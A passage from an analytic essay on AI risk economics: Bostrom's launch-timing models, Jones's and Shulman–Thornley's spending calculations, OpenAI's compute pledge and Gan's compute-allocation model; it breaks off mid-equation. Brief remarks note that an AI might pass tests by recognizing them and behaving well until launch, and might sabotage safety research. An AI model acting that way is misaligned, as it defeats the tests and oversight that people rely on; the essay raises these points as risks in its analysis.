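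A better life after the launch shortens the best wait, but only up to a point. Even if the quality of life became infinitely high, the acceptable risk in the worked example would be 19.8 percent, so a brief wait would still be worthwhile. Once life after the launch is good enough, improving it further changes little, because the chance of reaching it matters most. When that life is much better than the present one, discounting shortens the wait instead of lengthening it, because an impatient person dislikes postponing the improvement. If life becomes twice as good, the best wait is 3.1 years with no discounting and 1.5 years with a 3 percent discount rate.

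The curvature in the last row of the table applies to life-years instead of consumption. Bostrom takes a value of 0.26 from health economics. Someone with this curvature would accept a gamble between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately only if the chance of winning were at least 60 percent. The value matters a great deal when the gain is large. In the choice between now and never, a curvature of 0.26 lowers the highest acceptable risk from 97 to 93 percent, while a curvature of 0.9 would lower it to 30 percent. The health studies asked about lives of ordinary length, so applying their results to a life of 1,400 years is a long extrapolation.

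### A pause once the system exists

So far the risk has fallen at a constant rate. Bostrom expects safety work to go faster once the dangerous system exists, because researchers can study it directly, run it in confinement and use it to help with their work. The easiest problems go first, so progress then slows. In one of his scenarios, the system exists already and its risk falls as follows:

| Period after the system exists | Yearly fall in risk | Risk at the end, starting from 20% |
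|---|---|---|
| First 3.6 months | 70% | 13.9% |
| Next year | 25% | 10.5% |
| Next 5 years | 5% | 8.1% |
| Later | 2% | Keeps falling slowly |

With the assumptions in the last row of the previous table, the best pause is 3.6 months if the initial risk is 5 percent, 1.3 years if it is 20 or 50 percent, and 6.3 years if it is 80 percent or more. Each pause ends exactly when safety progress slows in the invented schedule, so that schedule almost entirely determines these lengths. More generally, a pause is most useful while researchers are learning fastest.

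This also gives Bostrom a reason to speed up capability research. He sums up the policy of building the system quickly and then pausing before launch as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose the system is five years away, the initial risk is 20 percent, and safety work lowers it by 5 percent a year until then. If society could have the system immediately, it would do best to take it and pause for 1.3 years before launching, which is 3.7 years earlier than waiting the five years and launching without a pause.

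Hurrying development and then pausing before launch is dangerous if the pause never happens. With the pause, society would launch at a risk of 10.5 percent, compared with 9.4 percent if it developed at the normal speed and paused for nine months, though it would then launch more than four years later. If competition made a pause impossible, the risk would be the full 20 percent after hurrying, compared with 15.5 percent after the normal five years of development. The model also leaves out any transition risk that hurrying adds.

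The best pause also depends on how dangerous the world is during the wait. Bostrom thinks that systems just short of superintelligence are more likely to raise death rates quickly than to lower them quickly, because they could help people make biological weapons or start wars, while new medicines need years of trials. If the death rate doubled once the system existed, the best pause for a starting risk of 20 percent would shrink from 1.3 years to about 6.6 months.

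If medicine improved without superintelligence, it would be best to wait longer before launching superintelligence. Bostrom imagines that people become confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90 percent within five years. Waiting 50 years would then carry the same risk of death as waiting less than ten years does today. The best wait lengthens even before the treatments arrive, because people can already expect to live long enough to benefit from a later launch.

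### Tests and what they reveal

Safety work can also show how dangerous a system is, so that people can decide whether to launch it. In Bostrom's testing model, the initial risk is unknown and equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent. Researchers run a test every time safety work has lowered the risk by another 20 percent. A system fails a test with a probability equal to its current risk, so one with a 20 percent risk passes four times out of five.

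The seven possible risks average 50 percent, and safety work lowers that average to 40 percent by the first test. If the system passes, the average falls to 24 percent, because the most dangerous systems would probably have failed. If it fails, the average rises to 64 percent. We can therefore learn a lot from a single result about whether the system is extremely dangerous, but the tests are bad at distinguishing a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one.

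With tests, people replace a fixed launch date with a rule, such as launching after several passes and waiting after a failure, which preserves the option value of waiting. Bostrom compares the best rule with the best fixed date in eight scenarios. In the scenario above, tests postpone the average launch from 3.9 years to 5.1 and lower the average risk from 22.9 to 20.6 percent. If safety progress is instead 10 percent a year in the five-year phase, tests bring the average launch forward from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raise the average risk from 15.4 to 16.9 percent. People are still better off, because they launch the safer systems sooner.

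The gains from testing are small, from 0.06 to 3.58 percent of expected utility. Bostrom says this is partly because the tests in his model are rare and insensitive, and notes that real tests could also guide later safety work. But they could also mislead, because a system that recognized a test might behave well until launch.

### Who should want an early launch

An average over the whole population hides large disagreements about when to launch. In the worked example, someone with ten years left to live should launch immediately at any risk up to 31 percent, while someone with 60 years left should wait 4.9 years, until the risk has fallen to 6.7 percent. Bostrom adds that poor or unhappy people have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch than people with comfortable lives.

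Some moral views give extra weight to benefits for the worst off. Bostrom argues that this extra weight shortens the best wait, since the old, the sick and the poor would all gain from earlier deployment. He finds that people in poor countries have fewer remaining years of life on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger.

The argument depends on what makes someone badly off. On one view, a life is complete at about 70, so dying at 30 is a great misfortune but dying at 90 is not. This view would give priority to the young and make the best time to deploy much later. Bostrom rejects it, arguing that old age seems to have little to offer mainly because it now brings illness and loneliness. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two thirds of whom would give up at most one month out of a year of life in exchange for excellent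 health.

Many old people would prefer to wait for the sake of their grandchildren, but Bostrom replies that young people also have parents and grandparents who can't wait long. He expects these two concerns to roughly cancel out.

### How a pause could backfire

In the models, a single planner chooses the launch date, but in reality nobody has that much control. Bostrom also lists more than a dozen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm beyond delaying AI's benefits.

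A pause that comes too early might look pointless and make people less willing to pause later, when it would help more. If campaigners call for a pause that never happens, and no catastrophe follows, the public may stop believing their warnings. A pause could also last too long and become a permanent ban. Even without a ban, the people in charge might find a new reason to wait each time the launch date approached.

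A pause could also shift AI development to secret projects, less scrupulous companies or less cooperative countries. An exemption for national security could push development into the military, with less public oversight and more emphasis on destructive uses. Countries might break an international agreement or come into conflict over accusations of cheating. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, AI could advance very suddenly afterwards, without giving society a chance to adapt to weaker systems first. During the pause, people would still face the dangers of existing AI and other technologies.

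The remaining failures are political and economic. Regulators might impose paperwork that slows useful products without making anyone safer. Campaigning could draw governments' attention to AI's strategic importance and intensify the race, or radicalize some supporters. AI companies might unite against safety researchers. Enforcing a pause might require a powerful system of control that a dictatorship later uses. A recession could make people see politics as a fight over shrinking resources.

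Bostrom gives no probabilities, so the list can't show that a pause would do more harm than good. Some of the failures also rule each other out, since a pause that everyone ignores will not become a permanent ban. He also mentions possible benefits, such as more funding for safety research from people who see it as an acceptable alternative to pausing.

The risks of a pause depend on who pauses and how. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to use its lead over competitors to take extra precautions. This needs no new regulator and ends automatically when a rival catches up, but the lead may be only a few months. A government moratorium could last longer, but with a greater risk of bureaucracy and military exemptions. A worldwide ban with effective inspections would leave fewer places for secret development but would be the most likely to become permanent. He suggests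 that if the United States and China were level in AI development, they could suspend large training runs for a limited period and let inspectors check that their biggest AI centres were idle.

### What the life-expectancy calculation leaves out

Many of Bostrom's critics accept his algebra but reject his choice of what to count. The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, is dismayed that someone known for defending the interests of future generations would leave them out of a paper on risking extinction. Bostrom states the omission plainly, but Haggstrom suspects that doing so lets him publish an argument for speed without having to defend it as advice. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, summarizes the result as favouring superintelligence under most circumstances, so some of the caution is lost when others report it.

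Bostrom has answered that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He treats it as one part of a more complex morality, and thinks it is useful to work out what each part implies. He adds that governments act more as if they cared about their present citizens than about everyone who might ever live equally. His critics respond that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether any exist. Climate policy and nuclear waste storage suggest that voters give future people some weight, though governments spend far more on the living.

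Another objection is that many people would refuse the gamble. In Bostrom's analogy with heart surgery, the patient chooses the operation, whereas a company or government would choose to deploy advanced AI for everyone. Haggstrom argues that nobody should take such a step without the informed consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss consent. But waiting leads to the deaths of some people who would have accepted the risk, so no launch date could satisfy everyone. A vote would at least let people weigh the danger of launching against the danger of waiting.

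A related objection concerns a footnote in which Bostrom says that the probability of catastrophe could also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. The 97 percent limit would then allow someone to kill 97 percent of humanity for certain, provided the other 3 percent could live another 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find that monstrous, yet anyone who cares even a little about humanity's future should prefer it to a 97 percent chance that nobody survives. Bostrom replies that deliberately killing people may differ morally from allowing technology to advance, even if the expected deaths are equal, and that some people object to such unequal outcomes. This reply addresses the objection to deliberate killing, but it doesn't make the gamble more attractive.

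People also care about things other than how long and how well they live. They want their children to do well and the world to continue, and perhaps they want to live in a society they understand. Haggstrom expects most people would be appalled to be asked what chance of an AI apocalypse they would accept in exchange for living to 1,000. Bostrom's defenders cite falling birth rates and low savings as evidence that people care little about the distant future. That evidence is weak, because someone can decide against having another child and still want humanity to survive.

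Critics have also called the figure of 1,400 years arbitrary. It matters a great deal for the choice between now and never, but it hardly affects the timing. In the worked example, raising the figure to infinity shortens the best wait only from 3.2 years to 3.1. Lowering it has more effect. If a successful launch gave people 100 years instead of 1,400, the best wait would be 5.4 years, and with 60 years it would be 8. If only one person in ten received the 1,400 years and everyone else kept their 40, the average would be 176 years and the best wait 4.2 years. The calculation uses the average, so it does not account for the unfairness of that outcome.

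Ordinary medical research might also give people long lives. Bostrom models a large fall in mortality without superintelligence, but he doesn't estimate how likely it is or include it in his main results. He agrees that progress in longevity medicine, or in preserving people's bodies for later revival, would make a longer wait better for people now alive. If the death rate before the launch were half what he assumes, the best wait in the worked example would be 6.2 years.

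Finally, a catastrophe could be worse than death, for example if whoever controlled the AI kept everyone else in permanent servitude. In Bostrom's model, a failed launch means zero further years of life. If failure were as bad as success is good, the acceptable risk would fall by half, to 4.9 percent, and the best wait would be about three years longer.

### The same example with future people included

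Bostrom planned to analyse the impersonal view in the same paper, but he left it out for length and says he may never return to it. Binder's formula gives a first answer if we assume that humanity's long-term survival is so valuable that nothing else affects the decision, and that a successful launch removes all other extinction risks. The initial risk is again 20 percent and falls by 20 percent a year.

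| What the decision-maker counts | Risk at launch | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Life-years of people now alive, with Bostrom's death rate | 9.8% | 3.2 years |
| Life-years of people now alive, with the actual death rate | 3.0% | 8.4 years |
| Humanity's survival, with other extinction risks of 1% a year | 4.3% | 6.9 years |
| Humanity's survival, with other extinction risks of 0.1% a year | 0.4% | 17 years |
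| Humanity's survival, with other extinction risks of 0.01% a year | 0.04% | 27 years |
| A billion-year future with no other extinction risks | About 1 in 220 million | 79 years |

The last row uses the argument in *Astronomical Waste* that the only loss from waiting is a slightly shorter future. The acceptable risk is more than 20 million times lower than in the first row, but the wait is only about 25 times longer, because risk falls at a steady proportional rate, tenfold every ten years. If someone expects other dangers to be very high, the impersonal view can even favour an earlier launch than the person-affecting view does with the actual death rate.

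The two views differ much more when safety work is slow. If the risk starts at 20 percent and safety work lowers it by only 5 percent a year, people who count their own life-years should launch immediately, given Bostrom's death rate. Those who count humanity's survival, and put other extinction risks at 0.1 percent a year, should wait 46 years.

The case for each of the long waits depends on safety work continuing to succeed at the same rate for decades. If progress in the worked example stopped after ten years, the impersonal view would favour launching then, at a risk of 2.1 percent, unless people had some other way to reduce the danger. More people would also die during a long wait, and AI might have saved many of them. At the current death rate, more than a billion people would die in 17 years, compared with about 200 million in 3.2 years.

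Few people hold either view in its pure form. Suppose people alive today would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. At Bostrom's death rate, they could wait 11 years instead of 3.2, which would reduce the risk at launch from 9.8 percent to 1.7 percent.

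## How much money to spend on reducing AI risk

A government that can't decide when companies deploy advanced AI can still pay for work that makes it safer. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) tries to calculate the right amount. In an earlier paper, Jones asked how much danger to accept in exchange for growth. In this one, he assumes that AI will arrive anyway, so the only benefit of spending is a lower chance of extinction, and the cost is the consumption people give up.

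### A life valued at $10 million

Jones begins with a rough calculation. US agencies value a statistical life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). If the danger lies 10 to 20 years ahead, spreading that amount over those years would mean spending roughly 5 to 10 percent of GDP a year.

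These figures are an upper limit, because they assume the money removes the whole risk. If it removed only a tenth of the risk, at most a tenth as much would be worth spending.

Jones then compares AI with Covid. During the pandemic, the United States lost nearly 4 percent of GDP as people limited their economic activity in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent. He argues that many experts think the AI risk over the next decade is at least that large. At the same ratio, a 1 percent risk would justify giving up about 13 percent of one year's GDP, or 1.3 percent a year for a decade.

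The comparison is loose. Jones says there is little sense that 4 percent was the right amount. An earlier model he built with two colleagues implied that Americans should have been willing to give up 28 percent of GDP to avoid the pandemic, assuming a mortality rate of 0.44 percent. Many people also died despite the lost output, so the risk it removed was not 0.3 percent.

### What the money buys

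Suppose that society spends a share s of GDP on safety every year for T years, after which the catastrophe either happens or doesn't. In Jones's model, the probability of extinction is then

δ = δ₀ × [1 − φ + φ(1 − ξ)^(sT)]

Here δ₀ is the probability with no spending, and φ (phi) is the fraction of that risk that money could ever remove. ξ (xi) is the effectiveness of spending, measured as the fraction of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate. In the baseline, δ₀ is 1 percent, φ and ξ are both one half, and T is ten years. Spending a year's GDP therefore cuts the risk from 1 to 0.75 percent, and spending a second year's GDP cuts it only to 0.625 percent.

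Society should keep spending until the last dollar does no more good than it would have done as consumption. Jones rearranges this condition as

s/(1 − s) = η × δ × L

The first factor, η (eta), is the percentage fall in risk when spending rises by 1 percent. The second is the risk itself, and L is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. If a life is valued at $10 million and a person consumes $56,000 a year, L is about 180. If η is 0.01, which Jones considers a cautious guess, and the risk is 1 percent, the right-hand side is 1.8 percent.

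His full model gives much larger shares:

| Change from the baseline | Best share of GDP each year | Remaining risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
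| Danger 20 years away | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

More effective spending can lower the best share, because less money is needed for the same reduction in risk. In the last row, Jones adds a future population as large as today's and values each newborn's life at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old, which triples the loss from extinction. The other rows include only people now alive.

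Since nobody knows the inputs, Jones also runs 10 million simulations. He draws the initial risk from 0 to 2 percent, the fraction of it that spending can remove from 0 to 100 percent, and the other main inputs from similarly wide ranges. The best share of GDP to spend averages 8.1 percent, and it is at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the simulations. The average rises to 18.4 percent if one future generation also counts, and to 20.7 percent if the initial risk can be as high as 10 percent.

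In a third of the simulations, the best amount is zero. This happens when

ξ × T × W < 1

where W is what people would pay to remove all the removable risk, as a share of one year's GDP. In the baseline, W is about 0.6 and the left-hand side is 3. If spending were a fifth as effective it would be 0.6, and if the initial risk were 0.1 percent it would be 0.3. In either case society should spend nothing.

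### An apparent error in the cost

These results conflict with Jones's rough calculation. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years would cost each person about $134,000. It would lower their risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 if a life is valued at $10 million. Even eliminating all the risk that spending can remove, which is half the total, would be worth only $50,000.

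The March 2025 paper appears to contain a units error. Jones counts ten years of spending in calculating the fall in risk, but only one year of lost consumption in calculating the cost. His slides from August 2025 show the same results. Counting every year's cost in full removes T, the number of years, from the test for zero spending, so the baseline figure drops from 3 to 0.3, or about 0.4 without the approximation in his formula. The first dollar then returns about 40 cents, and the best amount to spend is zero.

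The best amount also falls to zero in every other row of the table except the last, where it falls from 29.5 to 2.7 percent of GDP. By a rough estimate, some spending would be worthwhile in about one in six of the simulations instead of two in three. With the other inputs at their baseline values, spending is worthwhile only if the initial risk exceeds about 2.4 percent. The best amount is 8.3 percent of GDP if the risk is 5 percent, and 15.8 percent if the risk is 10 percent, which is the same amount Jones reports for a risk of 1 percent.

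The correction weakens the case for spending several percent of GDP, but not necessarily the case for spending a few billion dollars. If the lives of about 340 million Americans are valued at $10 million each, an extra $1 billion is worth spending when it cuts the probability of extinction by at least about 1 in 3.4 million. In Jones's baseline it cuts the probability by only about 1 in 8 million, but in his formula the first billion reduces risk barely more than the hundredth. If the best projects are much better than the rest, the first few billion could easily be worth spending.

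If returns are logarithmic, as described earlier, the best total to spend is the value of the lives at stake multiplied by k, which measures how tractable the problem is. If each doubling of spending cut the risk by just 0.01 percentage points, the best total would be about $490 billion, or $49 billion a year for a decade. This example rests on a made-up number, as Jones's does, but it shows that the shape of the returns matters as much as the size of the risk.

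### The government's usual test

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley reach a conclusion similar to Jones's without modeling the whole economy. They list measures the US government could fund against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, and ask whether the list passes the cost-benefit test that agencies already apply to road safety and pollution. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people.

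They take most of their risk figures from the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the risk over the next century at 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the combined risk is

1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) = 17 percent

At a constant rate, that is about 1.85 percent per decade. If a catastrophe killed 5 billion of at most 9 billion people, each American would have at least a 5/9 chance of dying in it, so an American's risk of dying in such a catastrophe over the next decade is about 1 percent. Shulman and Thornley note that this is about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

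They expect the whole list to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to cut the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The rest of the calculation is short:

- A cut of 0.1 points lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points, which saves an expected 181,500 of 330 million people.
- At $7 million a life, the low end of the Department of Transportation's range for 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
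- Discounting at 7 percent a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion, still well above the cost.

About 80 percent of the benefit goes to Americans already alive. Shulman and Thornley consider a 0.5 percentage point cut in risk more realistic. With that cut, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3 percent discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

The weak point in Shulman and Thornley's argument is their estimate that their measures would cut risk by 0.1 percentage points. They defend it by asking us to imagine many worlds that match our evidence about this one, and they judge it plausible that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand. This explains what the estimate means but gives no evidence for it. The estimate implies that their measures reduce risk about 20 times as much per dollar as spending does in Jones's baseline.

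AI is also a small part of the calculation. Of the roughly $320 billion in itemized costs, about $300 billion is for biological threats and at most $10 billion is for AI safety and governance. The pandemic measures could pass the test by preventing another Covid, which wouldn't show that the AI work is worth its cost. But the AI work costs so little that it passes if it cuts the risk of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000.

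### What voters would accept

Shulman and Thornley also argue that governments shouldn't base this spending on the value of future generations. Doing so would justify almost any sacrifice today for a tiny cut in the risk of extinction. A government that accepted this could pay scientists large salaries to abandon slightly risky research, or build underground colonies whose residents train to restart civilization. It would have to raise taxes and cut pensions and medical care to fund these projects. Strict limits on new technology could also deprive people of cures and longer lives. They conclude that a democracy could not maintain the policy, because voters would remove the government.

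They think this does little harm to the future, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies most of the best measures. Additional measures also achieve less once others are in place. In their example, an engineered pathogen has a 10 percent chance of spreading and, if it spreads, a 10 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1 percent. Safer research would halve the first chance, and early detection would halve the second. Either measure alone removes 0.5 percentage points of risk, but whichever one a government adopts second removes only 0.25.

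Future generations still count to the extent that today's citizens are willing to pay to protect them. If each American were willing to pay $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges that help survivors rebuild after a catastrophe.

The argument about democracy is convincing when the sacrifices are extreme. The claim that policies based on cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as more expensive ones is harder to assess, because Shulman and Thornley don't estimate how much risk the more expensive measures would remove. Voters also might not accept everything that passes a cost-benefit test. A tax of 8 percent of GDP to prevent a disaster that most people have never thought about would be hard to defend in an election, even if the calculation behind it were sound.

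### How uncertain the risk is

To show that experts take the danger seriously, Jones cites a survey of AI researchers. The Australian Treasury lecture describes a version with 2,778 respondents, whose median estimate of the long-run chance of human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment was 5 or 10 percent, depending on how the question was worded. Both figures exceed the 2.4 percent threshold, but the model uses the chance that everyone dies within about ten years, which could be much lower.

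The survey is also disputed. In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, the economist Lashkari lists overconfidence and question framing among the survey's possible biases. He quotes one critic who says that people already worried about extinction funded and phrased the survey. He also quotes a former president of a leading AI association, who objects to asking how much to worry instead of analysing the risks carefully. Shulman and Thornley have a similar reservation about an earlier survey, in which small changes in wording changed the answers by an implausible amount.

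Ord's 10 percent is the risk that AI destroys humanity's long-term potential, which it could do by taking control permanently without killing 5 billion people. If his 10 percent includes such outcomes, the calculation overstates the number of deaths, although people would presumably pay to avoid those outcomes too.

### Whether money can buy safety

No one has measured how much a billion dollars of safety work lowers the probability of extinction. Jones assumes a wide range of values for this effect, and in his August slides he still lists which strategies are effective as an open question. He suggests slowing AI development while investing in safety research, or focusing on narrow AI for uses such as medicine.

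Both suggestions would change AI development itself. Lashkari points out that most proposals for reducing AI risk would do the same, so it may be hard to separate safety spending from a decision to build AI more slowly. Safety spending would then also delay medicines and reduce growth, and Jones leaves out these losses.

The economist Joshua Gans goes further, arguing in *i think we will be ok* that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligence is to slow AI progress dramatically, and that this won't happen because AI is too valuable. If he were right, a larger research budget would achieve little. But he offers no evidence that research on testing or controlling AI systems is useless, and even a small chance that it works could justify a modest budget.

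With a very large budget, funders would also run out of people to hire. One percent of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year (Gilson, 2026). At $500,000 a person, that would pay for about 620,000 people, while the safety field has about 1,100. Experienced researchers can train only a limited number of newcomers at a time. Some of the money could buy computing power, but people would still need to design and interpret the experiments. A budget that rose over several years would probably achieve more than the constant share of GDP in Jones's model.

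### What a life is worth in a catastrophe

Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, agrees with Jones that society should invest significantly in safety, but questions whether a value of life based on small individual risks, such as those of dangerous jobs, applies to extinction. Applying it assumes that extinction is exactly as bad as the sum of the individual deaths. Extinction could be much worse, because nobody would be left to carry on, but people may not be willing to pay even the amount this assumption implies to prevent it.

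She looks for evidence in spending on asteroid defence, which also protects against a danger that could kill everyone. By a generous estimate, the United States has spent $3 billion on finding asteroids and learning to deflect them. She roughly estimates that this lowers the chance of an asteroid wiping out the US population over ten years by 0.0012 percentage points, which saves about 4,000 expected lives. That implies a value of about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the $7.5 million benchmark that Jones uses for a catastrophe ten years away. At $0.75 million, the best amount to spend in his baseline is zero, even if he counts the cost of only one year.

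Low spending doesn't prove that people place a low value on survival. Chevalier notes that in a 2023 survey, 60 percent of Americans thought asteroid defence should be NASA's highest priority, and only 9 percent thought NASA should not work on it. Voters may be unable to judge whether a government is spending enough on a very unlikely event. They would find AI risk even harder to judge, because experts can't agree on its probability.

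A country that prevents an AI catastrophe protects everyone, so each government has a reason to let others pay. Chevalier warns that if the United States restricted its own AI companies, other countries might speed up their own AI development. Some of the money would then buy less safety than a calculation for one country suggests.

### Recommended and actual spending

Shulman and Thornley put worldwide spending on catastrophic AI risk at less than $100 million a year. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a partly AI-written forum post by Impatient_Longtermist (2025), estimates just over $100 million for 2024 and infers from Jones's paper that the United States alone should spend 3,000 to 15,000 times as much. Its spending estimate is out of date. The funder list discussed earlier implies about $1.8 billion of philanthropic money for 2026, though totals vary with the definition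 of safety and this one omits the AI companies' own spending.

For scale, US private investment in AI reached $285.9 billion in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The consensus forecast in Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) puts capital spending by the largest US cloud companies at about $800 billion in 2026, though not all of it is for AI.

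| Recommended or actual spending | Amount per year |
|---|---|
| Average of Jones's simulations, 8.1% of US GDP | $2.5 trillion |
| Capital spending by the largest US cloud companies, 2026 forecast | $800 billion |
| 1% of US GDP | $310 billion |
| US private investment in AI, 2025 | $286 billion |
| Amount Jones calls straightforward to justify | $100 billion |
| Philanthropic funding for AI safety, 2026 expected | $1.8 billion |
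| AI measures on Shulman and Thornley's list | Up to $1 billion |

Jones's recommendation, one percent of US GDP, is about 170 times the expected philanthropic funding, so nobody is following it. But the recommendation, and therefore the gap, depends on an invented measure of effectiveness and an apparent error in the cost. Philanthropists already expect to spend more than Shulman and Thornley budgeted for AI. Current funding may still be insufficient, because Shulman and Thornley want governments to fund everything that passes a cost-benefit test, and their list wasn't meant to be complete.

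We can't tell how much society should spend on AI safety from how much companies invest in AI. Investing several hundred times as much in AI as in safety could be sensible if nobody knew how to use more safety money, but that ratio would be too high if each extra $1 billion spent on safety cut the probability of extinction by one in a million.

A better reason to suspect underspending is that whoever pays for safety receives only a small part of the benefit. Even a government that applied the test perfectly would count only its own citizens, and Americans are about 4 percent of the people a catastrophe would kill. Shulman and Thornley consider a measure that costs $1 trillion and cuts the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious assumptions, it is too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a group of countries that share the cost.

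Safety work has to reduce risk by more to justify a donor's money than a government's. A commenter on Impatient_Longtermist's post objects that the best global health charities save a life for about $5,000, roughly 1/2,000 of the official US value of a life. At that price, $1 billion saves 200,000 people. To save as many in expectation, counting only the 8 billion people now alive, $1 billion of safety work would have to cut the probability of extinction by 1 in 40,000. By the US government's standard, a cut of 1 in 3.4 million would be enough.

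## Dividing compute between safety research, capability research and customers

Safety researchers at an AI company need chips as well as salaries, and the company can't quickly get more chips by spending more. Gan notes that Anthropic gets most of its compute through multi-year commitments made well before it uses the chips, and that demand has historically exceeded the company's supply. In the short run, extra compute for safety research therefore has to come from capability research or customers.

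Compute is a useful unit for studying how much safety work to do, because each percentage point given to safety visibly slows progress or worsens service to customers. Auditors can also count chips more easily than they can judge the worth of a researcher's ideas. But measuring compute misses safety work that needs little of it, such as writing a plan for shutting down a misbehaving system.

### Promises of a fixed share

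The best-known promise of compute for safety research is in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), which announced a new team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over four years.

Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the safety team never received anything close to the promised share. Six people familiar with the team's work told him that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. According to one of them, nobody had settled how to calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent at first and most of the total in the last year. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024 and did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment. Tech Brew later cited a *New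 Yorker* report that the team got only 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware.

In August 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the pledge as at least 20 percent of compute for "safety efforts across the entire company", in a post that Windows Central's *Sam Altman re-prioritizes safety processes at OpenAI* reproduces. Jan Leike, a former OpenAI safety researcher who had co-led the team, had already said the company hadn't kept its commitment, as The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* points out. The new wording is broader because work on the safety of existing products could count towards the 20 percent.

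Even if OpenAI had kept its original pledge, the pledged compute would have become a smaller share of the company's total as that total grew. If the total doubled every year, 20 percent of what the company had in July 2023 would be 1.25 percent of what it had four years later.

Other proposals apply to a company's whole research programme. In a 2024 *Science* paper, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Gan cites Anthropic's estimate that safety took about 6 percent of its research compute in one week of 2026. The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 sets no such share. According to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to 'self-police' AI development*, the accord's four points cover internal controls, a team to check them, outside auditors and a board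 committee.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, suggests that the US government require frontier companies to use at least 70 percent of their compute for outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research that they publish. At most 5 percent would be left for capability research.

A fixed share is easy to announce, but the right share depends on how expensive safety is, and that can change as AI improves.

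### The safety tax

The safety tax is the money, time or performance a developer gives up to build an AI system safely instead of unsafely. It includes both safety research and the losses from using safer methods once researchers have found them. The AI Futures Project gives examples of such losses, although it doesn't use the term. A company might forbid its models to reason at length in ways people can't read, pay for other AI systems to monitor them, or choose safer algorithms that are only a tenth as efficient. If its compute doubles every six months, the company would need about 20 months to make up for that tenfold loss.

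The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt has written about how the safety tax may change as AI grows more capable and automates both safety and capability research. The change depends largely on which kind of research AI speeds up more. Suppose that building the next model takes 12 months and making it safe takes 15, with both kinds of work starting together. The tax is then a delay of three months. If AI makes capability research ten times faster and safety research three times faster, the model is ready in 1.2 months, but the safety work takes five. The delay grows to only 3.8 months, but the safe model now takes more than four times as long as the unsafe one, and a competitor could build three more generations during the delay. If AI instead sped up safety research tenfold and capability research threefold, the safety work would finish first and there would be no delay.

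Capability research may be easier to automate than safety research, because a company can quickly test whether a new method improves performance. It is harder to test whether a safety method would work on a system more capable than any that exists. A misaligned AI might also sabotage safety research, so people would have to check its work, which would slow the research down. But the AI Futures Project expects more capable AI to be useful for safety research, so it considers extra time most valuable late in development.

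### How the split affects danger

Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* calculates a probability of catastrophe from how compute is divided. It is a single-author preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the code and edit the draft, and says he checked all the output.

The model covers the period between an AI that fully automates coding and one that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The length of this period, 18 months, and Gan's 75 percent probability of catastrophe at full speed both come from an example by the AI Futures Project. The project says it is highly uncertain and offers the numbers "for the sake of example", so they are judgments rather than measurements.

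The first equation gives the pace of progress:

pace = φ(F) × (xK)^ε

Here K is the company's total compute and x is the share it uses for capability research. F is the capability of its best model, and φ(F) measures how much that model speeds up research. The elasticity ε determines how strongly the pace responds to compute. Gan sets it at one half, so halving the research share slows the pace to about 71 percent of its previous level, the square root of one half.

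If the company cuts capability research from 50 to 25 percent of its compute, it finishes in month 22.1 instead of month 18. The delay would be 7.5 months if compute stayed constant, but Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, so the slower company has more chips by the time it reaches each capability level. This growth also shrinks the slowdown over time. The company moves at 71 percent of the full-speed pace at the first level and 90 percent at the last. The AI Futures Project objects to constant shares because most of the extra time then comes while the danger is still low.

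Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, which lowers all later danger:

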